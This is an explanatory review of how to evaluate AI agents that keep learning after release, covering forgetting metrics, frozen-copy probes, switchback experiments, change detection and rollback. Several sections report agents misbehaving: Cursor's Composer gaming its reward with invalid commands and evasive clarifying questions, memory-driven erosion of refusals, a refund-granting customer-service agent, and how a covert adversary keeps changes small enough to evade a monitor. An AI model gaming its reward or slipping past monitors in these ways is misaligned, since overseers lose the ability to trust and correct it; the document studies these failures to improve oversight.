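$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\big),\qquad \text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(a_{j-1,j}-a_{0,j}\big)$$

*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in the ability to learn. A simple way to measure it is to train a fresh copy of the agent on task $j$ alone, for equally long, and subtract $a_{j,j}$ from the fresh copy's score. Here is an invented agent that learns three tasks in order:

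| Tested after | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Training on A | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Training on B | 95 | 80 | 30 |
| Training on C | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Fresh copy, trained on that task alone | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The agent's average performance is 75. Forgetting is 12.5, the average of a 35-point loss on A and a 10-point gain on B, which counts as a negative loss. Backward transfer is −5 because its baseline for A is the score of 80 right after training on A, not the later peak of 95. Forward transfer is 15. The agent has lost no plasticity by the time it learns B, but on C it falls 15 points short of the fresh copy.

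Averaging lets the gain on B offset part of the loss on A. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) avoids this by counting any improvement as zero forgetting. It also adds up forgetting over all of training, so a temporary loss counts even if the agent recovers before the last test.

If the passing score is 75, this agent has passed every task at some point, but it fails A at the end, so it isn't jointly adaptive. It may still be compatibly adaptive, which the evaluator could check by training it on A again and seeing whether it passes. Forgetting scores don't measure this, since an agent may forget a task completely and relearn it in minutes. Whether relearning that quickly is good enough depends on how much harm the agent does in those minutes.

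Forgetting depends partly on what the learner knew at the start. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested robot models on sequences of manipulation tasks and found that pretrained models forgot surprisingly little. All its experiments used the same task order, so the result may not hold for other orders.

### When a test teaches

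In Gaines's scheme, a task is an input that changes the controller's state, so testing an agent is the same operation as training it. Suppose an inspector gives the learning thermostat the reversal test, sees it adapt, and installs it on a normal pump. Its gain is wrong for that pump, so the shortfall goes from 8 degrees to 12, then 6, then 3, and the thermostat fails a task it would have passed before the inspection.

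An assistant with a memory could store the answers to a benchmark and score higher the next time without having become more capable. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that memories of refusing harmful tasks made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless ones. An agent that remembered its safety test might therefore look safer afterwards and be less useful.

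The usual solution is to test copies:

1. Save everything that carries experience forward, including weights, stored notes, files and the current conversation.
2. Load the saved state into copies that can read it but can't add to it.
3. Give every copy the same fixed set of test questions, called *probes*, each in a new session.
4. Give the same probes to a copy without the experience, as a control.
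5. Discard the copies and let the original continue.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, used this procedure on office assistants, giving them 40 probes after every 200 interactions. They first showed why the probes have to stay the same. An assistant working through real emails from the energy company Enron committed more and more privacy and other violations over time, but so did one without a memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

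A frozen copy can't show how the agent will respond to further experience, so measuring plasticity requires other copies that can keep learning. Freezing can also change behaviour directly, for example if the agent normally writes itself notes during a task. Tests on copies exclude the people the original deals with, who may have learned to trust or exploit it. They also miss any change that appears and disappears between two checkpoints.

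### How many histories to run

Two copies of an agent can start out identical and become quite different, because they meet different users or because the model picks its words partly at random. A thousand probes on one of them give a precise score for that copy and say little about the others. If scores vary between histories with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and a single probe has standard deviation $\sigma_p$, then the variance of the average over $n$ histories with $m$ probes each is

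$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{nm}$$

Adding probes shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average score is 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points across histories. With five histories and 100 probes per history, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. Increasing to 1,000 probes per history reduces it only to about 12.5 points, while using 20 histories with 100 probes each reduces it to about 5.

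Experiments in this field often use five runs, but five runs left Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm results too noisy for close comparisons. Testing two methods on the same histories removes much of this noise from the comparison. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) did this with 27 randomly ordered streams of coding tasks.

Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes many more runs. If none of five runs ends badly, the true share of bad endings could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a bad ending, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The runs also have to be independent. If all of a company's agents write to one shared memory, they count as a single run, however many customers the company serves.

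### Following trajectories

Probing a deployed agent shows how it has developed so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to also find out how else it could have developed and how it is likely to change. Ideally, evaluators would test the agent after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when each user's copy keeps learning something different.

They describe an agent at any moment by its *behavioural profile*, which consists of its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). A change in one part of the profile can spread to others. They cite a model that brought up goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "nerdy" personality. That happened in ordinary training before release, but they expect similar surprises when agents learn while in use.

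An agent can reach a bad profile through *benign drift*, without anybody intending it. For example, a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patient privacy. In *adversarial steering*, somebody deliberately chooses the agent's experiences, perhaps by asking a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken its refusals.

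Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, for many sessions. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause learning and test each copy. Behdin and colleagues similarly advise developers to stress-test learning agents by deliberately altering rewards and observations.

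The results would show which profiles the agent can reach and how often it reaches them. They would also be training data for a *predictive monitor*, a program that takes an agent's current state and upcoming inputs and forecasts its later profile, with a stated uncertainty. The survey of reachable profiles matters most against benign drift, because it estimates how often ordinary use goes wrong, while the forecast matters most against steering, because an attacker can pick inputs that ordinary users would almost never produce.

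### Sensitive dependence and multiple attractors

A forecast is possible only if agents in nearly the same state stay similar for a while. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, at a rate called the *Lyapunov exponent*. If the difference between two agents doubles every session, an evaluator who knows an agent's state to within 0.1% can forecast about ten sessions ahead. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten more sessions.

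The sandbox has a different weakness, which is that it can miss some of the behaviors an agent could settle into. Learning may have several *attractors*, regions that nearby learning paths enter and then stay in. For example, a customer-service agent might grant an undeserved refund, get a good rating, and so grant more refunds, which bring more good ratings. Another copy that never grants the first undeserved refund stays strict. Testing in a sandbox without pushy customers would reveal only the strict agent.

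Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single example can prove that either problem exists. Two nearly identical agents that rapidly diverge show sensitive dependence, and one run that settles somewhere new shows that there is another attractor. Ruling out either problem requires a claim about every state the system could be in.

One diverging pair of agents is not enough to show that learning is chaotic. Two copies of a language model can diverge just because they randomly choose different words, and two agents on opposite sides of a boundary between attractors will separate even if their learning dynamics are not chaotic. An evaluator would have to hold the random choices fixed and check that the gap keeps growing exponentially across many pairs.

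Sampling can't prove that there is no bad attractor, but it can show that few histories lead to one. If 299 randomly chosen histories all end well, then at 95% confidence at most 1% of such histories end badly. This is useful evidence about benign drift, but it means little for steering because an attacker doesn't choose histories at random.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents that are easier to predict. One option is a *contractive* learning rule, which shrinks the differences between copies of an agent. If two copies receive the same inputs and their differences shrink by 10% per session, only half a percent of the original difference is left after 50 sessions. But the effect of any early lesson fades at the same rate, so a contractive rule has the same drawback as leakage in an adaptive controller.

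A second option is to choose the agent's internal goals carefully. An agent that seeks novelty will visit more of its possible states but may be more sensitive to small differences, whereas one that avoids surprise is steadier but may get stuck. Developers could also stop an agent from accumulating experience past the point where forecasts are reliable, or install circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer track the agent. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a related safeguard that tests each proposed memory before the agent keeps it.

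Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five objections:

- **General-purpose learners may be unavoidably chaotic.** They reply that nobody knows yet, and that their proposed experiments would help to settle it.
- **Agents are already impossible to test fully, because users build new ones around existing models.** They agree that this is a problem and see their approach as part of the solution.
- **Output filters are enough.** Filters will still catch plainly harmful text, they answer, but may miss new tendencies or detect them too late.
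- **Developers already explore possible behaviours by attacking and fine-tuning their models.** The aim is similar, but that work ignores what a particular deployed agent has experienced.
- **Older research on online learning already tests learners after each step.** That works for a few well-defined tasks, but not for general-purpose agents that learn separately from each user.

The reply about chaos leaves the most questions unanswered. If the experiments found chaos, long-range forecasts would fail and evaluators would have to rely on frequent probes and circuit-breakers.

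### Do language-model agents gain from experience?

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from existing ability by running each system in two ways. In one, it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other, it starts each problem afresh. The difference in average reward, divided by the room for improvement, is the *normalised gain*:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

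In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history left in the conversation. Most of the dedicated memory systems gained less, and the most expensive of them, ACE, gained 8.6%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

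Gain can be misleading when it is reported without reward. When Sonnet 4.6 kept its experience in a notepad that it edited, its gain was still 18.2%. But its reward, measured against a common reference, was only 3.5%, compared with 22.3% for the version with the full history. The notepad version must have done much worse when it started afresh, which made its gain look larger.

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain at the points where conditions change. They call the gain on the first problem after a change *stability*, since it comes from knowledge that still applies, and the gain on the following problems *plasticity*. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable, while the systems with a full history and the coding agent Claude Code adapted fastest. This kind of plasticity measures how much an agent is learning now, not whether its ability to learn has declined, and sequences of a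 few dozen problems may be too short to reveal such a decline.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is larger, with 120 series of five professional assignments. Each assignment builds on the ones before, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

Those numbers don't show how much it learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 47% of all assignments and finish about 25% of all series. If later assignments are harder, a steady pass rate could hide some learning. The benchmark allows a run to start at any level, so evaluators could compare an experienced agent with a fresh one on the same assignment. Feedback and a second attempt raised the share of passed assignments by a median of 5.3 points, but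 much of that gain may come from correcting the same piece of work.

Learning from experience can also make an agent perform worse. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, an agent that kept separate memories for different types of coding task scored 0.063 higher on average than one with a single shared memory, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with the shared memory therefore scored slightly lower than the one that did not learn.

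Most of these scores measure how well the agent did but not how experience changed its approach. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) evaluates both in streams of machine-learning research tasks by measuring how earlier experience affects the agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

### Safety after ordinary use

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Afterwards, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

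They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly became unsafe at round 60. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This looks like a move from one attractor to another, but a single run can't show how often such collapses happen. Models that trained on data they had generated became less safe gradually.

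Zhao and colleagues gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only and then tested them with harmful requests. The share of these requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, for example, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The researchers also tested agents every 20 steps as they learned continuously. Most of the increase came early, and no model returned to its original level.

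Longer prompts did not cause the increase. In the continuous version of the web test, 51% of harmful requests succeeded when GPT-4o had its memories, but only 38% did when equally long instructions replaced them. Part of the increase reflected a gain in capability rather than a loss of caution. In household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose because the memories had corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete harmful tasks it had previously bungled.

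Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted a violation only if the copy with memory behaved unsafely, the copy without it behaved safely, and the unsafe content came from the memory. For instance, one assistant gave out an old address although the current email contained a correction. On two simulated office streams, memory systems that search widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while one that favours recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers had picked these probes because at least one system failed them in a pilot. The rates were lower on randomly chosen probes, but they also rose with experience.

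Most systems still showed an upward trend when the interactions were shuffled, so the content of their memory mattered more than the order in which they acquired it. This is some evidence against strong path dependence, at least in office work where no single episode changes everything the way the refund did.

They found the same trend in agents that run commands on a developer's computer. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords or other credentials in 2 of 20 probes on one platform and 6 of 20 on another. No agent on either platform pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

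*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) shows how small losses accumulate with a calculation in which a 1% decline per generation compounds to 40% after 50 generations. The measured declines were less regular. Zhao and colleagues' agents declined steeply at first and then more slowly, so an evaluator who assumed a constant rate would have overestimated their later decline. The evaluator would also have missed the collapse in Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

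These experiments apply one part of Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal, the use of repeated probes. They provide less evidence about the full range of possible paths, since most used prepared tasks or recorded messages that didn't react to the agent. None steered an agent through a long series of chosen experiences or measured how fast nearly identical agents diverge.

Forecasting is the least tested part. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an assistant has retrieved from memory before the assistant replies. It caught 97.0% of violations on one office stream and 98.4% on the other, although its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. The monitor predicts whether the next reply will be unsafe, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues want to predict what the agent will be like many sessions later.

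## Evidence after deployment

Tests on saved copies leave out the people and markets that a deployed agent deals with. Once the agent is in use, its developers can directly measure its effects on those people and markets, but the results apply only to the version they measured and the conditions at the time. Two companies have published accounts of products that learn from their users, and each checked its product differently.

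### Cursor Tab

The Tab model in the code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$, so the model learns to show nothing when $p$ is below 25%.

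Cursor's training method calculates each change to the model from the results of the model's own suggestions, so data from an older version would produce the wrong change. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each version stays fixed while people use it, and training happens on the company's servers between versions.

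The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, users with the same number of requests would accept only about 1% more suggestions. The larger benefit is fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, users rejected 70 of every 100 old suggestions and about 49 of the 79 that replaced them. Jackson and colleagues don't report the acceptance rate or the design of the comparison, so readers can't check whether the two models had similar users and tasks.

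Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. GitHub, which makes the rival product Copilot, explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

### Lyft's driver matching

The ride-hailing company Lyft went further in 2021 and adopted a matching algorithm that learns in real time. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how it works. Every few seconds, the system gathers the waiting riders and free drivers and chooses the matches with the highest total value. A match is worth more if it takes the driver somewhere with good prospects, so the algorithm estimates $V(s)$, the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After a trip from $s$ to $s'$ that lasts $d$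 and pays $r$, it updates the estimate:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ discounts later earnings. Suppose the algorithm values a driver's position at \$200, and a \$30 trip takes the driver to a place worth \$190 after discounting. The total of \$220 is \$20 more than the estimate, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the estimate rises by \$2 to \$202.

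Lyft limited what the algorithm could learn by restricting its estimates to weighted sums of factors such as the zone and the time of day. The company decided against deep neural networks because it considered them too opaque to run in real time in such a critical system.

### Why Lyft could not split its riders

The usual way to test a new product is an A/B test, which gives it to a random half of the users. This fails when one group's treatment affects the other group (*interference*). Suppose 100 riders want a car, 80 drivers are free, and a new algorithm's only effect is to claim drivers faster. The 50 riders assigned to it might get 45 cars and the other 50 riders 35. The new algorithm seems better by 10 cars, but 80 riders would get a car whichever algorithm served all 100.

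Interference can also hide a benefit. Lyft's algorithm spreads drivers more evenly across the city, which helps both groups of riders, so the difference between the groups would understate the improvement.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) measured this bias on the rental site Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment together. When Airbnb raised its fees on randomly chosen listings, bookings seemed to fall by 0.207 per listing. Comparing whole groups of similar listings showed that interference accounted for about a third of this fall. One likely reason is that guests who avoided the more expensive listings booked cheaper ones nearby, which made the fee increase seem to reduce bookings more than it did.

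Lyft instead used a *switchback experiment*, which turns the new algorithm on and off for everybody in a region at once. Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified version:

1. Divide two weeks into one-hour periods, separately for each region.
2. Take the hours of the first week in pairs. Choose an algorithm at random for the first hour of each pair and use the other for the second.
3. Reverse every choice in the second week, so that each algorithm runs once at, say, 8 a.m. on a Monday.
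4. Discard the data from just before and just after each switch.
5. Subtract the old algorithm's average result from the new one's.

At any moment, the same algorithm handles all the riders and drivers in a region, so neither algorithm can gain by taking drivers from the other's riders. Lyft ran the experiment in all its cities. With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to project from these results more than \$30 million a year in extra revenue.

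### Carry-over

Switchbacks have their own weakness, *carry-over*, which is the effect of one period's treatment on the next period's results. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing market like Lyft's. A good matching algorithm starts its period with drivers badly placed by the old algorithm, and leaves them well placed for the old algorithm's next period. Each algorithm's results therefore partly reflect the other's placement of drivers, so the experiment underestimates the difference between them.

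Suppose the old algorithm finds a driver for 80% of requests in the long run and the new one for 86%. After each switch, the market closes half the remaining gap to its new level every hour. If the two algorithms alternate strictly, the measured difference depends on the length of the periods:

| Length of each period | Difference using all hours | Difference without the first three hours |
|---|---|---|
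| 1 hour | 2.0 points | No data left |
| 4 hours | 3.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 8 hours | 4.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 24 hours | 5.5 points | 5.9 points |

The true difference is 6 points, but the experiment with one-hour periods would still produce an estimate of 2 even if it ran for a year. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the company needed periods of more than four hours to measure the settled effect.

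Longer periods mean fewer comparisons, since two weeks contain 336 one-hour periods but only 42 eight-hour ones. Counting more rides per period hardly compensates. In simulations in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026), shocks that hit a whole area or hour at once caused over 99.5% of the uncertainty in the result, although they explained only 28% of the variation between individual orders. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) reports that ride-hailing experiments seldom last more than two weeks and typically look for effects of only 0.5% to 2%.

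Discarding the hours after each switch is usually worth the lost data. Hu and Wager prove that halving the error requires an experiment about eight times as long without this step, but only a little over four times as long with it. The evaluator needs some idea of how long carry-over lasts, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of experiments to find out.

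Carry-over can reverse the result. A price rise on a busy evening puts riders off at once but attracts more drivers later, so its effect may start negative and become positive. In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) estimated curves of how effects changed over time in past experiments on a ride-hailing platform, and 68% of the curves changed sign. Randomly varying the length of the periods and making them about twice as long on average cut the mean squared error by a third.

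When carry-over is strong enough to reverse the measured effect, a more precise analysis can be more misleading. In Pankratev's simulations of this case, the most precise method reported a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction in 38% of runs, compared with 11% for a simple comparison of averages. The added precision reduced the uncertainty around the estimate without correcting its bias.

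A learning algorithm adds a second kind of carry-over, because it keeps what it has learned from one period to the next. If it keeps learning while switched off, it learns from a market that another algorithm is running. If it stops learning, its estimates may be hours out of date when it is switched back on. An evaluator has to choose one of these options and report the choice, since neither matches how the algorithm would learn if it ran all the time.

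Even a perfect switchback's result can also become outdated. Hu and Wager point out that an experiment run in December measures the effect under December's weather and holidays, and applying the result to July requires further assumptions. Lyft ran its test in 2021, when the pandemic had left it short of drivers. An algorithm that makes better use of scarce drivers may help less when there are plenty. To keep the evidence current after a full release, a company has to return to the old algorithm occasionally and accept worse service during those periods.

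### Detecting a change

Between experiments, a company can watch its agent's results for signs of change. Suppose users accept 30% of an agent's suggestions, and at some unknown moment the rate drops to 27%. The standard detector is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score, to which each observation adds the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before:

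$$\text{accepted: }\ln\frac{0.27}{0.30}=-0.105,\qquad \text{rejected: }\ln\frac{0.73}{0.70}=+0.042$$

The detector resets the score to zero whenever the score falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. The score falls by an average of 0.0022 per observation while the acceptance rate is 30%, and rises by about the same amount on average when the rate is 27%.

That average rise is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D$. If $\gamma$ is the average number of observations between false alarms, a classic formula puts the delay of the best possible detector at $\ln\gamma/D$. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains this as the evidence required, $\ln\gamma$, divided by the evidence per observation, $D$. With one false alarm per million observations, the delay is $13.8/0.00219$, or about 6,300 observations after the change.

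The true figure is about half that. The formula is accurate when false alarms are extremely rare and the change is large enough to spot fairly quickly, but a drop of three points is small. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that two older approximations become exact as the change shrinks:

$$\gamma\approx\frac{e^{h}-h-1}{D(P_0\Vert P_1)},\qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D(P_1\Vert P_0)}$$

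Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions before and after the change. A threshold of 7.7 is enough for one false alarm per million observations, with an average delay of about 3,100 observations. A threshold of 13.8 would give one false alarm in about 450 million.

The time needed to collect 3,100 observations depends on the traffic. If a tenth of Cursor Tab's requests led to a suggestion, the company would collect that many in seven seconds. It would get 40 false alarms a day, but it could cut these to one a year and still detect the drop in about 16 seconds. A single user who sees 200 suggestions a day needs over two weeks to produce 3,100 observations, so a fault that affects only a few users can go undetected for much longer.

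These calculations assume independent observations and known rates. Acceptance rates may differ by more than three points between Monday morning and Saturday night, so the detector needs a separate baseline for each period. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes a version of CUSUM for cases where the rate after the change is unknown, which uses whichever rate best fits the recent data.

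Sometimes the company never learns the outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead uses disagreement between models to detect failures, but its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run.

Running many detectors at once also produces many false alarms. A company that runs 100 tests a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect five false alarms a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers then start to ignore alarms or turn them off. In its simulations, a stricter standard for each test removed many false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive to real changes.

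### Rare harms and slow adversaries

Increases in rare harms take far longer to detect. Suppose an agent causes serious harm in one case in 100,000, and the rate doubles. After 3,100 cases, the expected number of harms is 0.03 at the old rate and 0.06 at the new one, so probably none will have occurred at either rate. In a million cases, the expected numbers are 10 and 20. An alarm set to sound at 16 or more harms per million cases would catch the doubling 84% of the time and give a false alarm in 5% of batches where the rate hadn't changed. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a day takes over three months to reach a million, and by then the doubling has caused about ten extra harms.

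A company can detect some problems sooner by counting near misses. If near misses are a hundred times as common as the harms and rise in the same proportion, counting them in 10,000 cases gives as much evidence as counting harms in a million. But an agent may learn to avoid the near misses that its developers count while the harms continue.

An adversary can delay detection by keeping each change small. The table gives the average delay for drops of different sizes from an acceptance rate of 30%, with one false alarm per million observations. Each row uses a detector built for exactly that drop, so a real detector would take longer.

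| Acceptance rate after the change | Average delay (observations) | Acceptances lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 3,100 | 90 |
| 29% | 19,000 | 190 |
| 29.9% | 340,000 | 340 |
| 29.99% | 870,000 | 90 |

The adversary does the most harm by choosing a drop of around a tenth of a point, which lasts long enough to outweigh its small size. Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary *covert* if the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, $\gamma$. In a case like this one, the adversary stays covert by shrinking the change in proportion to $1/\sqrt\gamma$. They find that, for a range of damage measures, total damage is greatest at this rate, which is the boundary of covertness.

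An adversary who keeps making small changes can also exploit a monitor whose baseline is regularly updated. If acceptance starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of a point each week, and the company resets its baseline every Monday, the rate will reach 27% after 30 weeks without any week looking unusual. Comparing with the original baseline reveals the fall, but also flags harmless changes such as seasonal variation.

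*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) found a similar problem in a monitor for simulated robots, even without an adversary. When the monitor adjusted its alarm threshold after every episode, it caught only 29% of failures, because the failures had raised the threshold. It caught 94% when it learned only from successful episodes, with false alarms in about 8% of successful episodes.

### Gates, fallbacks and rollback

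Detection helps only if the company can then do something about the problem. There are four common measures:

| Measure | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Update gate | Releases a new version only if it passes a set of tests | Delays improvements, and misses anything the tests leave out |
| Fallback | Hands control to a frozen version when a monitor raises an alarm | Someone must keep retesting the frozen version as conditions change |
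| Rollback | Restores an earlier saved state of the agent | Useful lessons learned since then disappear too |
| Retesting trigger | Starts a new evaluation after a set time, number of updates or alarm | Takes staff and computing time, often when nothing is wrong |

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a release check that Cursor uses daily for its coding agent, Composer. The company can release a new version every five hours, but each version must first pass a set of test suites without a significant drop in performance. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

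Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. The company was discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but the company caught it through monitoring and changed the reward.

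The more often an agent is updated, the more likely it is that a serious fault will get past the gate. A new version every five hours makes 144 a month. If each has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a month is about 76%. Small losses can also accumulate. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one, and tolerates a drop of a tenth of a point, could let through a total drop of 14 points in a month. Comparing every version with a fixed reference prevents this.

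The number of tasks also limits how small a drop a gate can detect. With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the measured difference between two versions typically varies by about 2.5 points by chance. The gate will often miss drops of less than about six points, unless both versions attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

To roll back an agent, the company has to know which version to restore. CUSUM helps because the last time its score was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began. But a rollback doesn't undo the agent's effects on its surroundings. If a customer-service agent spent a month granting undeserved refunds, its customers will go on expecting them. A fallback has a similar limit, because the frozen version takes over in whatever situation the learning version created. Switching repeatedly between two controllers can also cause instability, even if each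 is safe on its own.

Retesting on a fixed schedule is simple but can miss a sudden collapse, like the one Shao and colleagues saw in their simulated customer-service agent. Retesting after a certain number of updates, or when the agent's answers to fixed questions change, adjusts better to the pace of learning. Forecasting monitors might one day trigger a test before the behaviour changes, but they are largely untested.

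### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and developers change them so often. It recommends testing throughout a system's life and continuous validation of learning systems in the field. The guidebook is advice, so it sets no pass mark that an updated system must meet. It leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases.

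The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, is more specific about retraining. It says most AI models at the time did not learn by themselves in the field. If the military retrains a model under operational conditions, the report calls for *regression testing*, or repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has stopped working. It also warns that corrupted or poisoned data could make a retrained model much worse, and it supports monitoring during use. Regression testing suits a model that changes a few times a year, but it is less clear when to do it for an algorithm like Lyft's, which changes every few seconds.

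Medical regulators can approve some changes to a device before they happen. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. Under the ordinary rules, any other change requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

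The maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release only versions that find at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The approval would then include the test that every update must pass. But the maker has to describe the changes in advance, which is hard for an assistant that learns something different from each user. A plan for such an assistant would probably have to limit what its memory can affect.

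### Freezing agents or letting them learn

The main argument for freezing an agent at release is that evidence about it accumulates. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and causes no serious harm for 30 days. If it was frozen, those 300,000 cases show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious harm is below about one in 100,000, as long as conditions stayed the same. If it changed every five hours, each version handled only about 2,100 cases, enough to show only that its rate is below about one in 700. Combining the cases from all versions gives a lower limit only if the evaluator has reason to think the versions are similar.

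Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not a safer alternative, because as the world changes around them they either get worse or need people to step in, and both carry risks. In one of their simulations, a pendulum's joint gradually rusts. A policy that stopped learning before release eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also argue that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

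Cursor Tab and Lyft are two of Behdin and colleagues' main examples, but neither isolates the benefit of continued learning. Both companies reported improvements over an older system, not over a frozen copy of the new one, so Cursor Tab might have done just as well if Cursor had stopped training it on the day of the comparison. Behdin and colleagues also describe Lyft's switchback experiments as a check on safety, but Lyft's published results cover service, satisfaction and revenue.

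They acknowledge that their argument applies only where developers can trust the agent's reward signal. Composer got its feedback from real users and still found two ways to exploit it. Users could complain about broken commands within the hour, so the company had a good chance of noticing. A medical or financial agent might exploit its reward for years before anyone saw the harm.

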